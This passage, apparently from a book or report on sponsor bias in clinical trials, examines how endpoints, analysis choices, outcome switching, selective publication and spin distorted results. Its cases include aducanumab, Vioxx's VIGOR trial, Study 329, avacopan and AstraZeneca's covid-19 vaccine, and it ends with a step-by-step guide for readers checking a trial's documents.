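A trial with a run-in can still correctly estimate a drug's effects in patients who already know they tolerate it. To judge whether the result applies to anyone else, the reader needs to know how many patients entered the run-in and why some left, which the trial's patient flow chart may show. The monitoring committee has no comparison group for the patients who left, because they left before randomisation.

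### How long the trial lasts

A trial can be too small or too short to show harm. If 1,000 patients take a drug for six months and none suffers liver failure, the true rate over that period could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and the trial could not detect harm that takes a year to develop. Surrogate endpoints make this worse, because a trial that needs only a few hundred scans or blood tests also collects less evidence on safety.

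Short follow-up can also hide a loss of benefit. Suppose there are 60 deaths and heart attacks on the new pill in the first year, against 100 on the old drug, but 140 against 100 in the second. A one-year trial would show a 40 percent reduction, while a two-year trial would show none. The monitoring committee could make things worse by recommending an early stop for benefit, because nobody would see the second-year results. A typical antidepressant trial in Oostrom's data lasts about eight weeks, but many patients take the drugs for far longer.

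A short trial does not always help the sponsor. In the aducanumab trials, roughly 70 to 80 percent of first episodes of swelling occurred within the first eight monthly doses, while any benefit might take longer to build up. Heidebrink and Paulson argue for longer trials of these antibodies partly for that reason. The right length for a trial depends on how long patients will take the drug and how quickly its likely harms appear.

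### Aducanumab, from futility to approval

Biogen chose a demanding endpoint for aducanumab. In two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, it gave 3,285 patients a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months. The primary endpoint was a clinical score from 0 to 18, based on ratings of memory, judgement, personal care and three other areas. About a third of the patients also had repeated scans to measure their amyloid.

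Under the protocols' futility rule, outside statisticians would estimate each trial's chance of success once about half the patients had had time to finish. Both trials would count as futile if that chance was below 20 percent for both doses in each. To predict the remaining results, the method pooled data from the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in each. The monitoring committee received the method for review in advance.

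The data from 1,748 patients met the rule, and the committee recommended stopping. Biogen (2019) announced the end of both trials on 21 March and said that safety was not the reason.

The assumption behind the calculation was already wrong. In the interim data, patients on the high dose had declined 18 percent less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15 percent more in ENGAGE. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues later repeated the calculation without pooling and got a 59 percent chance of success for the high dose in EMERGE and zero in ENGAGE. With those figures, both trials would have continued under the rule.

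In October Biogen (2019) announced that a larger dataset, including 2,066 patients who had had time to finish, showed a benefit in EMERGE, and that it would seek approval. In the final analysis of EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points (22 percent) less than those on placebo (p = 0.012). The smallest possible change in one patient's score is 0.5 points. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo. A simple average of the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.39 better to 0.03 worse, so chance could explain it.

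Biogen thought ENGAGE had failed because fewer of its patients received enough of the drug. Changes to the protocol had raised the dose for many patients partway through, and EMERGE enrolled more of its patients after those changes. But the difference in exposure was modest. *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE* reports it as a cumulative 109 mg per kilogram of body weight in ENGAGE and 118 in EMERGE. The reduction in plaque was 16.5 percent smaller in ENGAGE. If removing plaque slowed the disease, ENGAGE should have shown most of EMERGE's benefit, but it showed none.

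In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's Billy Dunn told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it reduced amyloid plaque. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) acknowledged to the chair of the FDA's advisory committee that its meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The agency's statistical reviewer had objected that Biogen designed the trials to test a clinical endpoint and that no compelling evidence linked reducing plaque to a benefit. Three committee members resigned. Cavazzoni defended the decision in *FDA’s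 Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, arguing that the drug had reduced plaque in every study that measured it and that patients urgently needed treatments.

Few patients took the drug. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later cut that by nearly half. Several large health systems declined to offer it, and in 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in certain trials. Biogen (2024) ended sales and abandoned the confirmatory trial, which should have settled whether aducanumab works. The company said that neither safety nor efficacy was the reason.

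The monitoring committee's only role in this history was to recommend stopping the trials, which it did by applying a rule from the protocol. It did not choose the endpoint, the patients or the 18-month follow-up, or decide how to interpret the larger dataset or whether reduced plaque was enough for approval. The FDA made that last decision, and HHS OIG reports that the agency itself initiated the switch to plaque as a surrogate endpoint after Biogen had applied for traditional approval. The case is therefore weak evidence that sponsors choose easy endpoints, but strong evidence that a surrogate can get a drug approved when its clinical results are in dispute.

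### When a surrogate is good enough

Surrogates can bring effective drugs to dying patients years earlier. In the Medicare study, Naci and colleagues attribute about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022 to early access, although three of the 90 approvals account for 68 percent of the total. Trials with surrogates can also be smaller, which matters for rare diseases. A company that uses a surrogate the FDA accepts is doing what its regulator allows.

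A regulator's acceptance of a surrogate endpoint is less reassuring than it seems, because one approval can become the precedent for the next. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, because it raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency's review team thought the rise was too small to predict a benefit. By 2021 the FDA had approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and the reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished when the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in January 2025. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its internal council must advise on such applications. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

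A surrogate is best supported when trials of several drugs that work in the same way have shown that larger changes in the marker go with larger benefits to patients. If that evidence is incomplete, a surrogate may still be reasonable when the disease is serious, existing treatments are poor and a confirmatory trial with a clinical endpoint is already under way. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it grants approval.

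Amyloid plaque did not meet the first condition in 2021, and the evidence since then is mixed. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaque, slowed decline by 0.45 points (27 percent) in a large trial with a clinical endpoint. The FDA gave traditional approval to lecanemab in 2023 and to donanemab in 2024. But gantenerumab removed a similar amount of plaque in its trials and failed on their primary endpoint. A doctor considering the next such antibody would still need a trial that measured how patients fared.

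## Checking the analysis

A sponsor chooses the comparator, the endpoint and the patients without knowing how its trial will turn out. After unblinding, however, it can see every patient's outcome while some decisions about the analysis may still be open.

### Who holds the data

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. All the analysts worked for industry in 125 trials (20.8 percent), and another 155 trials had both industry and non-industry analysts. Among trials funded only by industry, 37 percent had only industry analysts.

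Outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis. Researchers promised in their articles to share data from 371 of the 600 trials, but the data were already available for only 16, and companies had fully funded just one of those. For 45 trials, the data would become available only after a regulator approved the product.

Doctors who put their names to a trial may not have the data either. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that some sponsors, especially companies, keep the final dataset to themselves. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting, the published results of Advantage, a Merck trial of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), left out some patients' deaths. When a reporter asked about one of the deaths, the first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

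Of the 409 most-cited trials with any industry funding, 364 (89 percent) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product. This does not prove bias, as Siena and colleagues acknowledge. They have no comparable figure for trials without industry funding, nearly all of which had no sponsor's product to favour. Doctors also tend to cite trials that give them a new treatment, so a list of the most-cited trials will contain few failures, whoever paid for them. Siena and colleagues also defined a favourable conclusion generously, including trials in which the drug helped only a subgroup of patients.

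The same study allows a fairer comparison, among industry-funded trials only. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 114 of the 123 trials that only industry analysts had worked on (93 percent) and in 250 of the other 286 (87 percent). Chance could produce a gap of that size, so the study is not strong evidence that employing the analysts tilts a trial's conclusion.

### The choices still open

A company that has not committed to an analysis plan in advance can decide later which patients to count, how to fill in missing results, when to stop counting and which outcome to call primary. Each of these decisions has several defensible options, and someone who already knows the results can pick the most convenient one.

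Statisticians usually do an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which the computer assigned them, even those who stopped taking the treatment. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that happen while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterwards. Suppose each group in the heart pill trial has 2,000 patients and 200 deaths and heart attacks, so the new pill is no better than the old drug. But 60 of the 200 events on the new pill happened after patients had stopped taking it, compared with 20 on the old drug, perhaps because the pill made people with failing hearts feel worse. An on-treatment analysis would compare 140 events with 180, a 22 percent reduction with a p-value of about 0.02.

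Missing results give analysts similar freedom to choose a method that favors the sponsor's drug. In a depression trial with 200 patients per group, 50 might drop out on the new drug and 10 on the old one. Suppose 96 of the 150 who finish on the new drug recover, as do 95 of the 190 who finish on the old one. If the analysts count only the patients who finish, the recovery rates are 64 and 50 percent, which clearly favors the new drug. If they count every dropout as a failure, the rates are 48 and 47.5 percent. Neither method is always right, since some dropouts will have recovered and others will not, so a careful trial reports both results.

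The cutoff date for counting events also matters, because a drug's advantage grows and shrinks as events accumulate. A monitoring committee that checks the data several times has to apply strict thresholds, but a company can pick the most favorable month after the trial ends without any such restraint, unless the analysis plan fixed the date.

The arithmetic is simplest for the choice of outcome. A useless drug that has a 5 percent chance of a false success on one outcome has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

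*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40 percent*

If a drug has no effect and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is about 40 percent. With 20 outcomes, it is 64 percent. The chance of a false success is often lower, because under the usual two-sided test half of the chance differences would go against the drug. That leaves about a 22 percent chance that at least one of the ten outcomes favours it. Outcomes in the same patients also tend to move together, which lowers the chance further. But a company that can also choose between two sets of patients and among three closing dates has many more than ten chances to find a favourable result. Naming a single primary outcome in advance removes the problem. Testing each of the ten outcomes at 0.5 percent also works, because it brings the overall chance of a false success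 back to about 5 percent.

### VIGOR, a trial with two closing dates

VIGOR, the large trial in which Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen but more heart attacks, appeared to have strong safeguards. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that an independent board monitored the safety of the 8,076 patients, and an outside committee judged each stomach event without knowing which drug the patient was taking. Only 2 of the 14 members of the steering committee, which oversaw the analysis and the drafting of the article, worked for Merck.

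The article counted stomach events until the trial ended in March 2000, but heart attacks only until 10 February. Three more patients had heart attacks after that date, all of them on Vioxx. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, set out both counts five years later. The figures below come from Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*:

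| Patients and period | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients, to 10 February | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three later cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients without a heart reason to take aspirin, to 10 February | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| The same patients, with the three later cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

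The article gave none of these counts. Bombardier and colleagues reported only percentages, 0.4 for Vioxx and 0.1 for naproxen, and presented the difference as a lower risk on naproxen. They also singled out the 4 percent of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of a history of heart disease or stroke but were not. They reported that the difference in heart attacks among the other patients was not significant. A doctor could easily conclude that Vioxx was safe for patients without heart disease.

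All three missing heart attacks were in that supposedly safer group. Curfman and colleagues argue that leaving them out produced a misleading contrast between the two kinds of patient. But adding them would not have made the difference in this group significant, as the last row of the table shows. The heart attack rate on Vioxx was also about 7 per 1,000 patient-years with or without the extra weeks. The bigger mistake was to treat a non-significant result from 13 heart attacks as reassuring when the interval included a tenfold increase in risk.

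The dates are harder to defend than the statistics. Someone deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its submission on 18 May 2000. A memo of 5 July shows that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks by then, at least two weeks before they sent in their first revision. According to a timeline in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck reported the three cases to the FDA on 2 August. The article published on 23 November omitted them.

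Accounts of the earlier closing date conflict. According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a date specified in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the investigators, told Pharm Exec, a trade magazine, that the monitoring board had decided during the trial to look at heart problems and had set the date itself. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that the study design did not specify a separate analysis of these events. If Schnitzer is right, the final report used a date chosen for a safety check during the trial. Whoever chose the date, the authors could have printed both counts when they revised the article.

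In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck reported 1.67 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. The company attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. Its evidence included trials without naproxen, two of them in early Alzheimer's disease, in which Vioxx had not produced significantly more such events.

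But deaths in the Alzheimer's programme looked very different depending on how analysts counted them. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that the programme's analysis plan called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and that investigators had followed most patients after they stopped the drug. Merck nevertheless reported deaths on treatment, 29 on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Another analysis of mortality gave a hazard ratio of 2.99, so patients on Vioxx died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. The two analyses may differ partly because they covered different trials and dates. One of the trials had no monitoring board, so nobody independent was comparing the deaths as they accumulated.

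### CLASS, six months of a longer trial

The maker of celecoxib, a rival to Vioxx, also wanted to show that its drug was gentler on the stomach. The published results of CLASS, its main trial programme, reported fewer ulcers on celecoxib than on older painkillers after six months. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the researchers already had data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage, but did not disclose them. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* calls the published figures misleading six-month data from two pivotal trials.

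The company's side defended the shorter period on the grounds that many patients had dropped out by the later months. If patients with early stomach trouble left one group faster than the other, those who remained in the two groups were no longer comparable. This was a reason to distrust the twelve-month figures, but they should still have been reported alongside the earlier ones so that readers could judge whether uneven dropout was a plausible explanation for the lost advantage.

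### Gabapentin and Study 329, where the outcomes changed

Gabapentin is an epilepsy drug that its makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, also tested for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Lawsuits over its marketing made the companies' internal documents public, and *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Vedula, Bero and colleagues, 2009) compared them with the journal articles. The paper identified 20 trials, 12 of which had been published. In 8 of those 12, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol.

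The protocols of the published trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted six of these and reported four as secondary outcomes. The articles listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new. The changes favoured the drug. When the original primary outcome was not significant, the company either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a different primary outcome.

Study 329 tested another drug, paroxetine, in teenagers with depression. Its protocol listed two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than placebo on any of them. After the first analysis, the researchers added 19 more outcomes. Paroxetine did better on four of these, and the 2001 article presented it as effective. A useless drug tested on 27 independent outcomes would be expected to produce one or two significant differences. Paroxetine produced four, but the outcomes were not independent.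 They all measured depression in the same patients, so a group that improved more by chance could do well on several at once.

In *Restoring Study 329*, an outside team (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the original data, following the protocol. They found that scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine, which the original article had played down. To check how the first team had recorded harms, they needed the forms doctors had filled in for each patient. The company let them view these only through a remote computer connection, and they managed to review the forms for 93 of the 275 patients.

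### Avacopan, nine patients after unblinding

These cases are old, and registration has since made it harder to change an outcome unnoticed. But a company can keep the registered outcome and change which patients are counted as meeting it. In June 2026 the academic authors retracted their article on the main trial of avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for inflamed blood vessels. *NEJM paper on Tavneos pivotal trial retracted by academic authors* (Moran, 2026) reported that they did so because, after the trial's database was final and the treatment groups were known, someone had reassessed whether nine patients met the primary endpoint.

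Reclassifying nine patients can change the result of a trial. Suppose each group has 150 patients, and 86 on the new drug go into remission, compared with 75 on the old one. The p-value is about 0.20. If reviewers take a second look and reclassify nine of the new drug's failures as remissions, the comparison becomes 95 to 75 and the p-value falls to about 0.02. The new classifications might be more accurate, but the second look would still bias the result unless the reviewers re-examined every patient in the same way, without knowing who had taken which drug.

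The European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in August 2026. Kansteiner (2026) reported the regulators' criticism of how the trial was run in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. British and American regulators were still deciding at the end of that month, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*. Canada has since followed Europe, more than four years after it authorised the drug in April 2022. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* states that the remaining evidence is insufficient and that existing patients can obtain the drug until May 2027.

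### How common switching is, and whether companies do it more

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trial articles as five leading medical journals published them, comparing each with the trial's earlier protocol or registry entry. On average, each article correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote letters to the journals about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months.

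Outcome switching also occurs in trials that companies don't fund. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62 percent had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome. Among 48 trials funded by Canada's public health research agency, the figure was 40 percent. None of the 150 articles mentioned the change. In a study of cancer trials, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found switching more often in those with non-profit funding.

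The evidence that companies switch outcomes more often than other researchers is therefore weak, which agrees with the Cochrane review's finding on selective outcome reporting. But a count of switches doesn't show which treatment they favour. An academic may switch to whichever finding looks most interesting, which could favour either treatment. A company gains only from switches that favour its own product, so the same number of switches could produce more sponsor bias in its trials.

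### How to check an analysis

A reader can detect many of these changes by putting a trial's documents in order of date and comparing them:

1. Open the registry entry and find the version from before the first patient enrolled. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, keeps earlier versions. Write down the primary outcome, including exactly how and when the researchers planned to measure it. "Depression score" is too vague, because it could mean the final score, the change since the start or the share of patients who improved by half, each at several possible dates.
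2. Find the earliest protocol and its amendments. The primary outcome should match the registry entry. For each change, note the date, the reason and whether anyone making it could have known the results.
3. Find the analysis plan and check that its final version came before unblinding. It should state which patients count, how the analysts will treat missing results and when counting stops.
4. Read the article last. Look for each planned outcome, then for outcomes that were not in the plan. Compare the number of patients assigned to each group with the number analysed. Check that benefits and harms cover the same period.
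5. If the drug has been through the FDA, look for the agency's own review. Its staff often work from the full data, and their counts may differ from the journal's.

The last step would have exposed the problem in VIGOR early. On 8 February 2001, eleven weeks after the article appeared, the FDA posted a review showing 20 heart attacks.

Some changes to a trial's plan are harmless. CONSORT gives the example of a trial that had planned to count only deaths. While the results were still blinded, its monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to be conclusive. The steering committee added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for heart problems, and the trial's published report explained why. A new analysis done after unblinding, such as Biogen's explanation for the failure of one aducanumab trial, can also be worth reading,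 but it is a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

### How well the remedies work

Dated plans are the most useful remedy because they let a reader check the analysis without the data. Siena and colleagues found an accessible analysis plan for 86 percent of trials funded only by industry and 62 percent of the rest. But a plan published with the article may be a late version, and they note that versions registered in advance are uncommon. Under CONSORT, the protocol should be signed off before the first patient is assigned to a group, and the analysis plan before the dataset is closed. A plan can only hold a company to its own choices, so it cannot stop the company from choosing a weak comparator.

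Independent reanalysis is a stronger check because it can uncover faults that no document reveals, such as a suicide attempt recorded under a milder name. But it is slow and rare. The reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the original article. Reanalysts also need their own analysis plan, because they know the published result and may hope to overturn it.

Promises to share data have not made reanalysis routine. SPIRIT cites a study of 224 covid-19 trials, of which 68 announced they would share patient data and 50 did so. James Wright, who drew attention to the missing VIGOR heart attacks in 2002, told CMAJ that journals should refuse any article unless they receive all the data. He was also a paid expert for law firms in the Vioxx litigation. His rule would have helped with VIGOR only if the editors had checked the data, and journals rarely have the staff to reanalyse what they publish.

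The CONSORT 2025 and SPIRIT 2025 guidelines add pressure to disclose who controlled the analysis. The funder's role should appear in the protocol under SPIRIT and in the finished article under CONSORT. Under SPIRIT, the protocol should also state who has the final say over the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In a survey of 200 trials fully funded by industry, the funder took part in the data analysis in 73 percent. But disclosure has been poor. In a separate sample of 200 published trials, half the articles did not report the funder's role at all.

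Knowing the funder's role would not have exposed the problem in VIGOR, because a steering committee made up mostly of outsiders would have reassured most readers. A less prominent item in CONSORT 2025 asks for the dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms. It would have been more useful, because an article that followed it would have had to print the two closing dates. But the standard depends on journals to enforce it. All five journals in the COMPare project endorsed CONSORT, yet together they published fewer than half of the letters pointing out where their articles had departed from it.

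## Checking for missing trials and favourable wording

All the checks so far start from a published article, so they can't help with a trial that was never published. They only partly help when an article reports the right numbers but describes them too favourably.

### How ten honest trials can mislead

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that does nothing. In each trial, 200 patients get the drug and 200 get a placebo. In every placebo group, 80 patients (40 percent) recover. In the drug groups, the number who recover varies by chance: 98, 92, 88, 84, 82, 78, 74, 72, 68 and 64. That adds up to 800 of 2,000 patients, again 40 percent, so the ten trials together correctly show no effect.

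Now suppose only the three luckiest trials are published. None is statistically significant alone, but a meta-analysis of the three would show that 278 of 600 patients (46 percent) recovered on the drug and 240 of 600 (40 percent) on placebo, with a p-value of about 0.03. Doctors would conclude that the drug helps about one patient in 16.

Nobody in this example broke a rule while running a trial. Every trial could have had good blinding, a fair comparator, a dated analysis plan and a monitoring committee that leaked nothing. The committees would not notice the problem, because each sees only one trial. The company may not have meant to deceive anyone, since its staff may have written up the encouraging trials first and never got round to the rest.

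### The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

To measure selective publication, researchers need a list of trials compiled regardless of their results. The FDA has one because a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of a drug application. The company must submit the protocol in advance and the results and raw data later.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one. The FDA had judged each trial by the primary outcome in its protocol:

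| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 74 trials, 23 (31 percent) had no published article. Among the 51 that did, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive in print. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 (51 percent) to be positive.

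Missing trials and favourable reporting both exaggerated the drugs' benefit. In the FDA's data, the drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials and 0.37 across the published ones. In the journal articles, the average was 0.41. Leaving trials out therefore added about 0.06 to the apparent benefit, and favourable reporting of the published trials added about 0.04. Overall, the journals inflated the benefit by 32 percent, and by between 11 and 69 percent for individual drugs.

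A common statistical check, the funnel plot, would have missed this. It sets each trial's result against its size, and should look lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied the check to the published articles from Turner's set, and the plots showed no sign of a problem, possibly because the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153.

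Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They also had no independently funded trials for comparison, so their figures do not show that companies hide more than other researchers do. Oostrom could make that comparison for psychiatric drugs and attributed between a fifth and nine tenths of the sponsorship effect to missing trials.

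### What improved with newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Again, half the trials were positive, and this time all the positive ones were published in journals. Journal articles reported 7 of the 15 other trials (47 percent) as unsuccessful. For the older drugs, that share was 11 percent according to the 2022 paper and 8 percent based on the counts in the 2008 paper.

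| Drug (year of approval) | Trials in FDA files | Positive, published | Not positive, published as such | Not positive, published as a success | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desvenlafaxine (2008) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vilazodone (2011) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Levomilnacipran (2013) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vortioxetine (2013) | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations (0.29 in the journals, 0.24 in the FDA's files), down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The improvement is smaller in relative terms because the newer drugs had a smaller benefit in the FDA's files, and the journals still inflated it by about 20 percent.

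All the exaggeration came from the two drugs approved first. Vilazodone is close to the invented example. A search of the journals would have found two trials, both successful, but the FDA knew of five more that had failed. The benefit was 0.28 in the published trials and 0.16 in all the trials together. A partial defence is that many patients in the unpublished trials took doses that the FDA did not clearly approve. When Turner's team counted only the clearly approved doses, the exaggeration almost disappeared. But one of the five failed trials included a group on 40 to 60 mg, a range that starts at the dose used in the successful trials, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the drug would want to know about all five.

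The paper's list of trials gives registry numbers for 22 of the 24 published trials but for none of the six unpublished ones. Someone who searched only the public registries would probably have missed all six, which were listed in the FDA's reviews.

Turner's team thinks that registration and reporting laws played a major part in the improvement, but notes that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have been enough to cause it. The data cover only four drugs, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

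### Who has the right to publish

A trial's contract may give the company a say in whether the doctors who run it can publish a disappointing result. Researchers in Copenhagen read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that local ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints on publication. None of the articles from these trials mentioned the constraints. They were still common in 2004, when 41 of 44 protocols had them.

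The same protocols show how much a results firewall can vary. In 16 of the 44 trials from the 1990s, the sponsor had access to the accumulating data. In another 16, it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. A sponsor with the right to stop a trial can end one that seems to be going badly, then use its being incomplete as an excuse not to publish.

A later and larger study covered 647 protocols, 456 of which mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these (86 percent), the industry partner could reject a proposed manuscript or at least review it first. Review lets a company correct mistakes or file for a patent before the details become public, neither of which need change the conclusions, but a right to reject lets it suppress the result. Readers usually can't tell which kind of agreement applied, because 197 of 268 published articles did not report the agreement described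 in the protocol.

### A neutral result written up as a success

The Cochrane review found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in others, which suggests spin. Spin is hard to define precisely, but it usually depends on which result an article puts first and which it presents as the main finding.

Suppose the heart pill trial was designed to show that the new pill is better than the established drug. Each group has 2,000 patients, and there are 196 deaths and heart attacks on the new pill and 200 on the established drug. The true effect could be anything from 19 percent fewer events to 18 percent more, so the trial has failed to show an advantage. The abstract could still report that the new pill "provided protection comparable to established treatment, with a significant benefit in patients under 60". The number of events would be correct, but the trial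 did not set a non-inferiority margin, so it can't support the word "comparable". And if the researchers looked at ten subgroups, one could easily have favoured the new pill by luck.

Two of the desvenlafaxine trials, for example, each failed on the planned outcome, and a single article reported them together. The planned analysis carried forward the last recorded score of patients who dropped out. The article instead used a statistical model, under which the pooled result was significant. It featured this finding in the abstract and at the start of the results section, but left the individual trials' failures out of the abstract and did not report them until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

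The model may well be the better way to handle dropouts, and pooling similar trials is often sensible. The fault was switching to both for trials that had failed, and putting the result where busy doctors would read it. Nothing in the article was false, and a reader who reached the fifth page could have worked out what had happened, which makes spin easier to detect than a missing trial. To detect it, a reader has to find the primary outcome in the protocol, look up its result in the article, and write a one-sentence conclusion before reading the article's.

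### When a monitoring committee objected in public

In March 2021 a monitoring committee challenged how a company presented its results. AstraZeneca had tested its covid-19 vaccine on more than 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. On 22 March it announced an efficacy of 79 percent, meaning the rate of symptomatic illness was 79 percent lower in vaccinated people than in those on placebo. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) said the figure came from an interim analysis.

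The committee had already seen later data. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) describes the letter it sent to the company and to government officials that night, and the weeks of argument beforehand. When the committee first saw the 79 percent figure, it had called it "unstable", because many possible cases of covid-19 still needed review. The competing figures were:

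| Figure | Data | Efficacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's announcement, 22 March | Cases to 17 February (141) | 79% |
| Committee's letter, the same night | Cases to 16 March | 75%, but possibly as low as 69% after review of 33 unresolved cases |
| Company's second announcement, days later | Primary analysis (190 cases) | 76% |

The committee accused AstraZeneca of choosing its best-looking figure over newer and fuller data. It wrote that such decisions "erode public trust in the scientific process" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2021). The company replied that the 79 percent came from a planned interim analysis. It then published the fuller result, which was 76 percent, 1 point above the top of the committee's range (AstraZeneca, 2021). With so few cases, chance could move any of these figures by several points. Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious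 Diseases, said he was shocked by the letter but still thought the vaccine was probably very good.

The dispute over the numbers was therefore minor. The committee had the stronger argument about conduct, because a company that knows newer figures exist should at least mention them. Merck's authors made a similar choice when they counted heart attacks in the VIGOR trial only up to an early closing date. The journal's editors took more than four years to raise concerns about that, whereas AstraZeneca had to correct its figure within days.

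Several things made that possible, and most trials lack them. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, who served on the committee or worked for it, explains that NIAID's director, not the company, invited its 11 members and that the institute paid them $200 per meeting. The US government funded the trial, and the committee advised a three-person group with two government representatives and one from the company. Pfizer's vaccine trial, which the government did not fund, had a separate committee.

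The committee also did not go public, because its members had signed a confidentiality agreement. NIAID revealed the objection in a statement issued after midnight, which WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) calls unusual. The Washington Post then obtained the letter. In an ordinary company trial, the committee would have written to the company, with no public body to pass the objection on.

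Timing also helped, because AstraZeneca announced an interim result while the committee was still at work and had fresher data than the announcement used. By the time a company drafts its final article, the committee has normally disbanded. David DeMets, a biostatistician who has served on such committees for nearly half a century, called a challenge to a press release "very uncommon". Stephen Evans, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said such disagreements usually stay private.

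The case shows that a monitoring committee can influence how a company words its results if a public funder appoints the committee and is willing to publish its objections. But committees may not generally do so, and even this one could not stop the first announcement.

### Registration and the fall in positive heart trials

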